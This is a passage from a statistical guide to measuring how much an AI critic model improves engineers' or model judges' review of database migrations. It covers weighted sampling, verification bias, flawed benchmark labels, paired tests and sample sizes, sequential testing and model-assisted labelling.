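| Faults caught by the engineer alone | 8 | 1 |
| Faults caught with the critic | 14 | 1 |

A case's *weight* is one divided by its chance of selection, so each labelled case stands for that many cases on the list. Of the 80 migrations in the sample, 18 are faulty, or 22.5%. The weighted estimate for the whole list is (16 × 2.5 + 2 × 22.5)/1,000, or 8.5%.

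Weighting also changes the lift. In the raw sample, the engineer catches 9 of the 18 faults (50%) alone and 15 (83%) with the critic. With weights, the engineer still catches 50% alone, but the assisted figure falls to (14 × 2.5 + 1 × 22.5)/85, or 68%. The critic helps mostly with destructive migrations, which the team deliberately over-represented, so the raw sample makes the critic look almost twice as useful as it is.

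Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If the assisted engineer had caught both of the ordinary faults instead of one, the estimate would have been 94%, and if the engineer had caught neither, it would have been 41%. The team has learned a lot about destructive migrations and very little about the rest, so it should report each group's result as well as the weighted total. The next section covers how many labels each group needs.

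The team can form the strata from anything it knows before labelling, including the critic's own verdicts. The sample can't include migrations that an engineer picked because they looked interesting, since their chance of selection is unknown, but the team can study those separately.

Models can also help choose the cases. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a model judge's scores correlate with human scores. Several other models score every item, and the method draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full collection. People then label that subset. On average, the estimation error was 18.7% lower than with a single random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels.

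Unell and colleagues' method reduces random variation but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right on average. That can be worthwhile with very few labels. But they tested the method on correlations between quality scores rather than on lift, and it helps only if the models disagree with each other in roughly the way they disagree with people. If all the models overlook the same kind of faulty migration, their scores can't help in choosing a subset with a representative number of those migrations. I would use a random sample for the main result.

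### Labelling only what the critic flagged

A team that saves time by sending the specialist only the migrations that the critic objected to will learn how many of the objections were right, but nothing about the faults the critic missed.

Medical researchers call this problem *partial verification bias*. For example, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that men usually have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test result is above some threshold, so doctors know little about how many men below it have cancer. In a study of a breast cancer test that shines light through the tissue, only 88 of 900 patients had the biopsy that would settle the diagnosis.

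In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) use the 900-patient study as one of their examples for comparing corrections. They also simulate the problem, and one of their settings is easy to adapt to migrations. Of 1,000 cases, 10% are faulty. The critic flags 60% of the faulty cases and clears 90% of the sound ones. The specialist labels 80% of the flagged cases and 40% of the others. The expected numbers are as follows.

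| | Faulty | Labelled faulty | Sound | Labelled sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 48 | 90 | 72 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 16 | 810 | 324 |

In the labelled cases alone, the critic appears to catch 48 of 64 faults, or 75%, and to clear 82% of sound migrations. The true rates are 60% and 90%. Weighting corrects both estimates. For the faults, 48/0.8 is 60 and 16/0.4 is 40, so the critic catches 60 of 100. But if the specialist had labelled only flagged cases, the critic would appear to catch every fault, and weighting could not correct that.

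Labelling only a few of the unflagged cases doesn't help much either. If the specialist labelled 20 of the 850, they would find about one missed fault on average, and each one found would count as 42 or 43 in the estimate. Finding none would give an estimate that the critic catches all faults, while finding two would give an estimate of 41%. The full title of the prostate study describes the corrections as inadequate "when there are few false negatives".

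For lift, the unflagged cases matter even more. If a clean report persuades the engineer to accept a faulty migration that they would otherwise have stopped, that harm happens in a case the critic didn't flag. A check limited to flagged cases would count the critic's help and leave out this damage. (Labelling only the cases where the two *judges* disagree is a different shortcut, which the next section considers.)

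### Where the right answers come from

The team has several possible sources of truth, and each is blind to something.

| Source | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Cheap to repeat, same answer every time | Anything nobody wrote a test for, and mistakes in the tests |
| Expert panel | Can judge purpose and context | Faults that all the experts overlook or that fall between their specialties |
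| Later outcomes | Shows what really happened | Slow or silent damage, and everything that the judge rejected |
| Planted errors | The fault is known in advance | Natural faults of other kinds, and how common faults are |

If the team also wants to know whether the critic reasoned well, checking only the final answer isn't enough. In one math example from Elasky and colleagues, the author model reached the right number using an important claim it hadn't proved. The critic accepted the claim without checking it, and still got full credit under the answer key.

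Later outcomes seem the most trustworthy source, but a rejected migration never runs, so the team would learn about false acceptances and nothing about false rejections. It could run the rejected migrations on a copy of the database, but then accepted and rejected migrations would be held to different standards of proof. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which the reference test was angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography. For the other 74, researchers relied on the absence of any sign of a clot during follow-up. Using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones tends to make a test look more accurate on both. The team should apply the same test to every migration in the sample, whatever the verdict.

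Planted errors are useful when natural faults are too rare. For the CriticGPT experiments, contractors inserted bugs. The specialist could take a migration that has passed a thorough check, insert a fault such as a dropped column, and keep both versions for different engineers to judge. Good judges should reject the faulty version and accept the original. Recording whether the judge named the inserted fault is also useful, because a judge who rejects the migration for an imaginary reason hasn't found the fault.

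The team should keep results on planted faults separate from the weighted estimates. Planted faults have no natural frequency, so adding them to the random sample would distort its mix of cases. They may also be easier or harder to spot than the coding model's own mistakes, since a critic can perform differently on human-written and model-written code.

Sometimes no single expert can certify an answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a way to use experts who can only rule things out. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a case isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. For a question with *K* possible answers, each belonging to one specialty, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is theirs. When the specialist says no, they record whether the model avoided that wrong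 answer. If the model avoids it in a share *q* of such cases, its estimated accuracy is

$$(K-1)q-(K-2)$$

With four options and *q* = 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Because these labels carry less information, it takes nearly four of them at that accuracy to match the precision of one ordinary label. The formula needs at least three options, so it doesn't apply to accepting or rejecting a migration, but it could help if the team asked a critic which of several subsystems had caused a failure.

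### What bad labels did to BigCodeBench

BigCodeBench is a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each, which reportedly exercise 99% of the branches in the code. Elasky and colleagues audited the benchmark after their debates kept turning up problems with the tasks despite this coverage. A model read each task's specification, tests, reference solution and debate, and listed anything that seemed unfair.

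It flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks, or 57%. Some tasks had more than one problem.

| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| Specification has several reasonable readings | 552 |
| Test crashes or demands something impossible | 358 |
| Test accepts trivial solutions | 243 |
| Specification contradicts itself or misdescribes the data | 72 |
| Specification gives away the solution | 6 |

About three quarters of these problems were serious enough to affect whether a solution passed. In one task, the specification required a series of dates that included both the start and the end, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Another test file used an undefined constant, so no program could pass. A third test file required three files in the same folder to have the same name.

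The 57% is a model's judgment. The researchers checked the flagging model against a stronger one on only five tasks, and the two agreed on all five. The audit had also independently found nine of the ten publicly reported faults they looked at. But the first pass seems to have missed quite a lot. Of the 494 tasks labelled fair in that pass, a later review led to changes in 122 and the removal of four more. The undisputed cases therefore contained many errors, which is a good reason to include some such cases in any review of the labels.

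Bad labels can reverse a result as well as obscure it. Suppose a sample contains 20 migrations labelled faulty, but eight are sound and failed only because of a broken test. Working alone, the engineer accepts six of the 12 real faults and four of the eight sound migrations. With the critic's help, the engineer does better on both, accepting three real faults and all eight sound migrations. Measured against the labels, however, false acceptances rise from 10 to 11.

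Elasky and colleagues use broken tests to explain the February result on Python tasks, where judges accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a debate and 30% with no arguments. If debate helped a judge see that a program met its specification, but a broken test failed the program, the judge's correct verdict would count as a false acceptance.

I'm not sure the explanation is right. The paper also argues that debate suffers because critics can win by pointing to broken tests, but that would lead judges to reject programs, which would lower the measured rate of false acceptances. The May paper says the experiment used the original benchmark, whereas Elasky and Nakasako wrote in February that they had used a cleaned version. That first cleaning dealt with far fewer problems, 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous specifications, so many faults could have remained. The May experiments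 used other datasets, so they don't settle the question.

There is better evidence that the labels mattered a great deal. Elasky and Nakasako report that the first repair raised judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points over the original benchmark, which is more than any lift in their later experiments. Some of that gain may have come from clearer specifications, which could have made the tasks easier to judge. Still, if a team measures a five-point lift with unchecked tests, errors in the tests could easily account for it.

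### When there is no agreed answer

Most of the BigCodeBench tasks had a right answer that the tests failed to capture. Other questions, such as whether a migration's documentation is clear enough for the next engineer, may not have one. Teams usually rely on the judgments of several people instead, and may want a model to supply some of them.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a way to decide whether that is justified. The test needs at least three human annotators and a random sample they have all labelled. For example, three specialists and a model might each rate the documentation of 60 migrations as clear or unclear.

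1. **Leave out one specialist.** For each migration, calculate what share of the other two agree with the model, and what share agree with the specialist who was left out.

2. **Compare the model with that specialist.** Suppose the specialist matches the others better on nine migrations, the model does on six, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well on 51 of 60, or 0.85, and the specialist on 54 of 60, or 0.90.

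3. **Apply the cost allowance.** Because a model is cheaper, the test subtracts an allowance, *ε*, from the human's figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Here the model has to be significantly above 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. A paired *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.012.

4. **Repeat for the other specialists and correct for multiple tests.** Testing three times gives the model three chances to win by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure limits the expected share of false wins, here to 5%. With three comparisons, one *p*-value of 0.012 isn't low enough by itself, but two of them are.

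5. **Compute the winning rate.** This is the share of specialists against whom the model wins. If it wins against two of the three, the rate is 0.67. The model passes at 0.5 or above.

Calderon and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 items, with 30 as the minimum for the *t*-test. In their experiments with ten datasets, the best model usually passed with fewer than 100 items when the allowance was 0.2, and in half the datasets with fewer than 50. When the allowance was 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150. On three datasets, the best model failed however many items they used.

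The model in the example passes even though the specialist agreed with the others more often, because the allowance permits a fairly large shortfall. To show that a model is *better* than people, a team would need trusted answers and an allowance of zero.

The test also doesn't show that the model is right, because it measures agreement with the remaining annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the majority's verdict would get a perfect average score, even if the majority was wrong every time. Poor annotators can also make the model look good by comparison, so the researchers advise reporting how much the annotators agree with each other, and using a smaller allowance and more items when agreement is low.

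Uneven labels are a more practical worry for the migration team. In a dataset of text summaries, human experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model passed the test for factual consistency, apparently because it was the only model that gave the top score nearly as often. If 95% of migrations are sound, a model that accepts every migration could pass for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the labels to correct for this.

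A pass also applies only to the kind of work tested. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. The test doesn't measure lift either, because it checks whether a model can stand in for an annotator, not whether a critic improves a judge. If the migration team uses the test to justify automatic labels, it should still avoid a labelling model closely related to the critic, because the two may make the same mistakes and so agree when both are wrong.

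### When the judges are people

A model can judge the same migration twice with nothing carried over from the first attempt, if each verdict starts from a fresh session. But an engineer who has already spent forty minutes on a migration will find the second attempt easier with or without the critic's notes.

The simplest solution is to use separate groups, with engineers assigned at random to work alone or with the critic. Schroeder and colleagues did this, and each of their annotators saw only one version of the task. This is harder for a small team because engineers vary. If one engineer catches 60% of faults alone and another catches 80% with the critic's notes, the 20-point gap may just be due to who the engineers are, and having them judge more migrations wouldn't show whether the notes helped.

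It is often better to have every engineer work both ways on different migrations. With 40 migrations, the team could randomly divide the engineers into four groups.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A | Migrations 1–20 alone | Migrations 21–40 with critic |
| B | Migrations 21–40 alone | Migrations 1–20 with critic |
| C | Migrations 1–20 with critic | Migrations 21–40 alone |
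| D | Migrations 21–40 with critic | Migrations 1–20 alone |

No engineer sees the same migration twice, and both halves of the sample get verdicts with and without the critic. If the groups are the same size, a skilled engineer raises the averages with and without the critic equally. The four groups also balance the order of the sessions. If everyone worked alone first, whatever the engineers had learned by the second session would inflate the critic's measured benefit. Tiredness could also make the critic look better than it is if everyone worked alone second.

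This design can't remove every order effect. After a session with the critic, engineers in groups C and D may keep looking for the kinds of fault it pointed out, which would raise their unaided scores and make the lift look smaller. The team can check for this by comparing the unaided scores from the first session with those from the second. If they differ a lot, the team can still compare separate groups using the first session alone, though with half as many verdicts.

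The conditions should also match daily use. The FDA notes that a radiologist's performance may depend on how many marks the software makes and whether they appear during the first reading or only afterwards. The migration team should therefore show the critic's notes at the same point in the review, and in the same format, as engineers will see them after deployment.

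## How many labels the comparison needs

How many migrations the team must label depends mainly on the smallest lift it wants to detect and on how often the critic changes a verdict.

### Judging the same cases both ways

Some migrations are plainly safe, and others would fool almost anyone. If the unaided and assisted engineers judged different sets of migrations, one set might happen to be easier, and the team would need large sets to average out that luck. When both groups judge the same migrations, each migration's difficulty shifts both scores in the same direction, so most of the luck cancels out.

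Suppose the engineers judge 75% of migrations correctly on their own and 85% with the critic. (These numbers are invented, like the others for the migration team.) The standard calculation gives about 250 migrations per condition, or 500 labels in total, if each condition uses a separate sample, but 155 labels may be enough if both conditions use the same migrations.

The paired calculation uses the difference in accuracy that the team wants to detect, *δ*, and the share of cases on which one verdict is right and the other wrong, *ψ*:

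$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.842\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. The matching test is *McNemar's test*, which ignores the cases where both verdicts are right or both are wrong. It checks whether the remaining cases favour one side more often than a fair coin would.

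If the critic turns 15% of verdicts from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, then *ψ* is 0.20, *δ* is 0.10, and the team needs about 155 cases. If the split is 12.5% and 7.5%, *ψ* is still 0.20 but *δ* is 0.05, and the team needs about 626 cases.

| Share of verdicts that change | Cases for a 10-point lift | Changed verdicts among them | Cases for a 5-point lift | Changed verdicts among them |
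|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 | 8 | 312 | 31 |
| 20% | 155 | 31 | 626 | 125 |
| 30% | 234 | 70 | 940 | 282 |

A critic that changes few verdicts, nearly always for the better, is therefore much easier to assess than one that changes many in both directions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about videos. Adding evidence to the prompt changed whether the answer was right in only 2.5–7.5% of cases, so a 3-point gain from that method was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from a method that changed more answers.

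The saving from pairing varies a lot. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 40 pairs of language models, the formula for unpaired samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

Before the audit, the team can only put limits on *ψ*. It can't be smaller than *δ*, and *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* sets the upper limit at the value for two tests whose errors are unrelated. For accuracies of 75% and 85%, the limits are 10% and 32.5%. With human judges, *ψ* will probably be towards the high end, because two engineers often disagree about a migration even when neither has seen the critic's notes.

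The formula assumes a simple random sample. If the team draws more heavily from some strata and reweights the results, it will usually need more cases.

### Labelling only the changed verdicts

When a verdict can only be accept or reject, the team can find *ψ* without any labels. If the engineer reaches the same verdict with and without the critic, both verdicts are right or both are wrong. If the verdicts differ, exactly one is right, so *ψ* is the share of verdicts that changed.

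It also follows that labels on the unchanged cases can't affect the difference in accuracy. The team can collect both verdicts on 155 migrations, set aside the 124 or so where they match, and send the specialist only the other 31. For a 5-point lift, it would send about 125 of 626.

The team can label only the migrations whose verdicts changed, because an unchanged verdict adds zero to the lift whatever its label would have been. Labelling only the migrations that the critic flagged, by contrast, would hide the faults the critic missed. The lift must still be divided by all 155 verdicts, not just the 31 that changed. If 23 of the changes are improvements and 8 are mistakes, the lift is 15/155, or 9.7 points.

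The same shortcut works for weighted error totals, because a false acceptance that happens both with and without the critic adds the same amount to each. The team can also use it to split the lift into what the engineer gained from good advice and what they lost to bad advice, if the specialist labels every case on which the critic, the unaided engineer and the assisted engineer don't all agree.

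In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) checked an update to software that detects irregular heart rhythms in recordings from implanted monitors. The old and new versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts reviewed only those.

The researchers also wanted the new version's own sensitivity and specificity. These can't be calculated from disagreements alone, so they had to assume how common the condition was and how well the old version still worked. They took the old version's specificity to be 72.7%, from an earlier study. When experts reviewed every recording in a second set, from other patients, the old version's specificity was 81.4%. The new version's estimated specificity was similar in the two sets, at 87.5% and 88.9%, but the apparent improvement was 14.8 points in the first and only 7.5 in the second. The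 patients may have differed, or the assumptions may have been wrong.

### Scores that need more labels

Labels on the cases where two sets of verdicts disagree are enough to determine the difference in accuracy, but not necessarily the difference in F1. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that also works for migrations. Of ten migrations, four are faulty. With the critic, the engineer rejects three that the unaided engineer accepts, and only one of those three is faulty. With or without the critic, the engineer rejects three other migrations and accepts the remaining four.

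The other three faults could be among the migrations that both verdicts accepted or among those that both rejected.

| Where the other three faults are | F1 for rejection, unaided | F1 for rejection, assisted | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the accepted migrations | 0 | 0.20 | −10 points |
| Among the rejected migrations | 0.86 | 0.80 | −10 points |

The same labels, with the same number of faults, give a different winner on F1 in each arrangement. The unaided engineer happens to score higher on macro-F1 in both, by 3 points in the first and 9 in the second.

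The difference in balanced accuracy is easier to estimate. It depends on the changed verdicts and on how many of the migrations are faulty, so the team needs only the disagreement labels and a good estimate of the number of faulty migrations.

For F1, a team can start with the disagreements and add labels until no possible values for the missing labels could reverse the result. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tried this on 3,200 pairs of classifiers, with 500 items per comparison, they needed about 121 labels on average to determine which classifier was better. Accepting a loss of up to 0.01 in F1 reduced that to about 75. The guarantee covers only the 500 items in the comparison, not future cases.

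Comparing confidence scores takes many more labels than comparing accuracy. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared classifiers in 108 settings. Labeling the cases where the classifiers disagreed was enough to settle every choice based on accuracy, but none of the choices based on a score that also depends on which cases a classifier was most confident about. This is because two classifiers can give identical answers and still rank them differently by confidence. On average, even the smallest set of labels that would have settled those choices was more than half of the total. This matters if the team plans to let the critic decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to an engineer.

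Labelling only disagreements also leaves shared errors hidden. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, two models gave the same answer to 257 of 321 medical exam questions, and 13 of those answers were wrong. A team that labelled only the disagreements would have learned which model was better but missed all 13 errors. The migration team should therefore also label a random sample of unchanged verdicts. If these are mixed in with the changed ones, the specialist can't assume that every migration in the pile is disputed.

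### When only a few verdicts change

The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly when few verdicts change. If the team can judge only forty migrations and a fifth of the verdicts change, it will have eight changes to analyse. With so few, it can calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the one it sees, treating each change as a fair coin toss.

| Changes for the better | Changes for the worse | Exact *p*-value | Mid-*p* value |
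|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

With fewer than six changes, the exact test can't reach the usual 5% threshold, even if every change is an improvement. The *mid-p* version is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares the two and finds that the exact test has considerably less power. *TRIAGE*, a review of how researchers evaluate clinical AI, notes that many prefer the mid-*p* version for small and moderate samples. The team should choose one before it sees the results, because a 7–1 split is significant at the 5% level under the mid-*p* version but not under the exact test.

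Small samples can detect only large effects under either test. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their authority, uses 45 scenarios per comparison. When ten results change, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18.5 points. When all 45 change, the difference has to be about 42 points for the same chance of detection.

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfairness, includes a similar calculation. If changes favour one side by three to one, an exact test needs about 30 changes for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. This is consistent with the migration example, where a 10-point lift with a fifth of verdicts changing means 31 changes, also split three to one.

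### Rare failures

Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to the failures that matter most. If 5% of migrations are faulty, 155 random ones will contain about eight faults. Suppose the engineer working alone misses four of these, but catches all four with the critic's help and makes no new false rejections. No critic could do better on this sample, but four changes in one direction give an exact *p*-value of 0.125.

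To study how well faults are caught, the team should base its sample size on the number of faulty migrations, not the total number of migrations. Suppose the team hopes the critic will raise the share of faults caught from 50% to 80%, with 35% of faults newly caught and 5% newly missed. The paired formula gives a sample size of 33 faulty migrations. At a 5% fault rate, the team would need a random sample of about 660 migrations to find that many, unless it sampled risky strata more heavily or planted faults itself.

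Labelling only the changed verdicts greatly reduces the number of labels needed, provided the judge is cheap to run. Suppose a model judge assesses 600 migrations with and without the critic, and 36 verdicts change from accept to reject while the rest stay the same. The specialist labels those 36 and might find 12 real faults and 24 sound migrations. Leaving aside the time spent reading critiques, the critic would then be worth using if one false acceptance does more harm than two false rejections. The team wouldn't need to know how many faults the other 564 migrations contain.

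Even if the team finds no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. If a failure happens with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. After 155 cases with no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 2%.

| Result | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| No shared errors in 30 unchanged verdicts | Up to about 10% |
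| No false acceptances in 155 random migrations | Up to about 2% |
| No false acceptances in 300 random migrations | Up to about 1% |
| No missed faults among 60 faulty migrations | Up to about 5% |

The last row would take about 1,200 random migrations at a 5% fault rate. With only eight faulty migrations, all of them caught, the judge could still be missing almost a third of faults. (The exact calculation gives 31%, because the approximation is poor for such a small sample.)

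### Putting an interval around macro-F1

McNemar's test doesn't apply to macro-F1, because macro-F1 isn't an average of separate scores for each case. Elasky and colleagues used a *bootstrap*, which resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample. The migration team could do the same with its 155 labelled migrations.

1. Draw 155 migrations at random from the sample, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
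2. Keep each migration's label together with its unaided and assisted verdicts.
3. Calculate macro-F1 for both sets of verdicts and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping the verdicts together in step 2 preserves the benefit of pairing. If a few engineers supplied all the verdicts, the team should resample engineers as well, since one engineer's habits can affect dozens of cases.

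The bootstrap can't compensate for a sample with too few faults. If the engineer caught all eight faults in the sample, they also catch every fault in all 10,000 resamples, so the bootstrap interval for the share of faults missed runs from 0% to 0%. The rule of three is better in this case because it gives an upper limit above 0%.

### "No lift found" and "no lift"

For the two unsuccessful pairings in the May 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. It is about 2.8 times the standard error. For debate compared with consultancy, it was about 3.3 points of macro-F1 for the gpt-oss pairing and 4.6 for the smaller Qwen pairing. The experiments could have missed smaller gains, so the researchers don't treat these results as proof of no gain.

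The intervals for the lift from one critique tell the two pairings apart.

| Critic and judge | Number of problems | Lift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | +18.5 | +14.6 to +22.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | About 120 | +17.7 | +7.4 to +27.9 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | About 120 | +14.0 | +3.6 to +24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Up to 988 | +2.3 | −1.0 to +5.7 |
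| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Up to 982 | −1.6 | −3.9 to +0.8 |

A gain of more than one point looks unlikely for gpt-oss, but the smaller Qwen judge might have gained more than five points, which many teams would value. It is fair to say that both tests failed, but only the gpt-oss result is good evidence that the critic didn't help.

With only 155 cases and similar variation, the minimum detectable effects for these two pairings would be about 8 and 12 points. A significant result can also be imprecise. In the logic pairings, the Opus critic's lift could be under 4 points or as high as 24, and a team comparing benefits with costs might reach opposite decisions at those two values.

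To show that the critic does no harm, the team has to set a margin in advance, such as five points, and check that the whole interval lies above −5. If a fifth of verdicts change and the true lift is zero, the team would need about 630 cases for an 80% chance of passing. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol for a trial that compares a dental scanner with X-rays, uses this kind of test with a five-point margin. Failing to find significant harm in forty cases is much weaker evidence than passing such a test.

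### Looking at the results early

The specialist's labels will arrive over weeks, and someone will want to check the results before they are all in. If the team runs an ordinary test after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as the result is significant, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) studies ranking language models as results come in. Rankings built from ordinary fixed-sample tests were wrong at some point in 30% of runs with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with a simpler paired test.

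One solution is to decide in advance when to look at the data. An *O'Brien–Fleming* rule sets a very strict p-value threshold for early looks and one close to the usual 0.05 at the end. With one look halfway through, the thresholds are about 0.005 and 0.048. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) combined such a rule with McNemar's test to search for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning. Its final samples contained 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs, and the biases it found changed decisions by 1.5 to 6 points.

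Another solution, which lets the team check the results after every label, is to use *e-values*, which *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes in terms of betting. Suppose the team starts with an imaginary dollar and bets half of its money on each changed verdict being an improvement. An improvement multiplies the money by 1.5, and a change for the worse multiplies it by 0.5. If the critic makes no difference, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare a lift when it reaches $20, however often it has checked.

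Eight improvements in a row would be enough, compared with six for an exact test that the team runs once. If improvements outnumbered changes for the worse three to one, the money would typically reach $20 after about 23 changed verdicts, though some runs would take much longer. The team has to label the changed verdicts in random order and place each bet before seeing the label. The team could also bet a second dollar on harm, but each dollar would then have to grow to $40 to keep the overall risk at 5%.

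*Rank Confidence Sequences* reports that a test which stays valid whenever it is stopped does only slightly worse at a planned analysis than a test designed for that analysis, and that stopping early can save many evaluations. It established which of 395 models belonged in the top three with 6.2% of the full set of evaluations. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to audits in which people choose the next cases and subgroups as they learn where a system fails.

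### Testing many kinds of case

The team will also want to know whether the critic helps with each kind of migration. If it tests 20 kinds and the critic makes no difference to any of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one result will look significant, assuming the tests are independent.

*Holm's correction* deals with this by putting the *p*-values in order and applying a stricter threshold to the smaller ones. With five tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on, until one fails. The five lifts from one critique have *p*-values of <0.001, 0.001, 0.010, 0.165 and 0.200. The third passes, since 0.010 is below 0.05/3, but the fourth doesn't, so the three successful pairings remain significant after correction. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 such comparisons, divided into families, and don't correct across the whole set, so the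 isolated results deserve less weight than the main ones.

Significant results from small groups can also overstate the lift, and the correction doesn't fix this. In a group of forty migrations, an exact test can't be significant unless the observed lift is at least 15 points, a net change of six verdicts. If the true lift is five points, any significant estimate will be at least three times the true lift. The team might then choose a kind of migration for deployment because its estimate was the most exaggerated.

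*Qistas* sensibly tests its main hypotheses only on pooled data. For groups of 30 to 40 pairs, it reports intervals but runs no test, and it marks any group of fewer than 25 as an insufficient sample. The migration team could make one exception and test migrations that delete data separately, if it names that group before the audit and budgets enough labels for it.

### Adding labels from a model

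The team could also ask a model to label thousands of migrations and use the specialist to correct the model's bias. *Prediction-powered inference* is the standard method. Let *s* be 1 when the engineer's verdict is right according to the specialist and 0 when it is wrong, and let *s̃* be the same score according to the labelling model. With *N* cases that only the model has labelled and *n* that both have labelled, the estimate of the engineer's accuracy is

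$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde{s}_j)$$

Suppose the model labels 2,000 migrations and marks the engineer right on 88% of them. On another 100, the model marks the engineer right on 86, while the specialist marks the engineer right on 91. The model's figure for those 100 is five points too low, so we add five points to the 88% and estimate 93%. This estimate is unbiased even if the model's labels are often wrong, but frequent errors make the correction noisy. A refined version of the method gives the model's labels less weight when they add little information.

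Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the model's labels can reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between *s* and *s̃*. This limit holds however many cases the model labels. They also show that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the labelling model is no more accurate than the judge or model under evaluation, so in that case its labels can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

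For example, suppose the engineer and the labelling model are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The model will correctly report 9% of the engineer's verdicts as wrong and mistakenly report another 9%, so half of the verdicts it reports as wrong are right. Here *ρ*² is about 0.39, so 100 labels from the specialist are worth about 164.

Savings in practice were often smaller than the theoretical limit. On two well-known benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that even the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. They also show that high agreement with the true labels does not guarantee a saving, because the model's labels can save nothing at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%.

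The saving can exceed this limit if the labelling model is much better than the judge, or if checking an answer is far easier than producing it. If the labelling model makes half as many mistakes as the judge it evaluates, the possible saving rises to a factor of four. Reporting probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels also helps somewhat, and dividing the cases into strata can help too.

The result applies to lift if the team considers only changed verdicts and measures how often the assisted engineer is right. With a three-to-one split, that is 75% of the time. To save more than half of the specialist's labels, the labelling model would have to be right about more than 75% of these migrations, which are the ones on which engineers reach different verdicts. The team would also need a large supply of unlabelled changes, which is expensive when people are the judges. These requirements apply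 even to a model that has passed the Alternative Annotator Test.

### Newer methods for scarce labels

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias to get a steadier estimate. Their method jointly estimates the failure rate, how often the labelling model catches a failure, and how often it raises a false alarm, using the labelled cases to rule out implausible values for the last two. For instance, if the labelling model caught 8 of 10 known failures, the method would keep the estimated catch rate between about 60% and 88%.

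In the experiments, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that treated high-confidence and low-confidence cases separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A team with only eight known faults should still be cautious, because the limits on the catch rate come from those eight cases.

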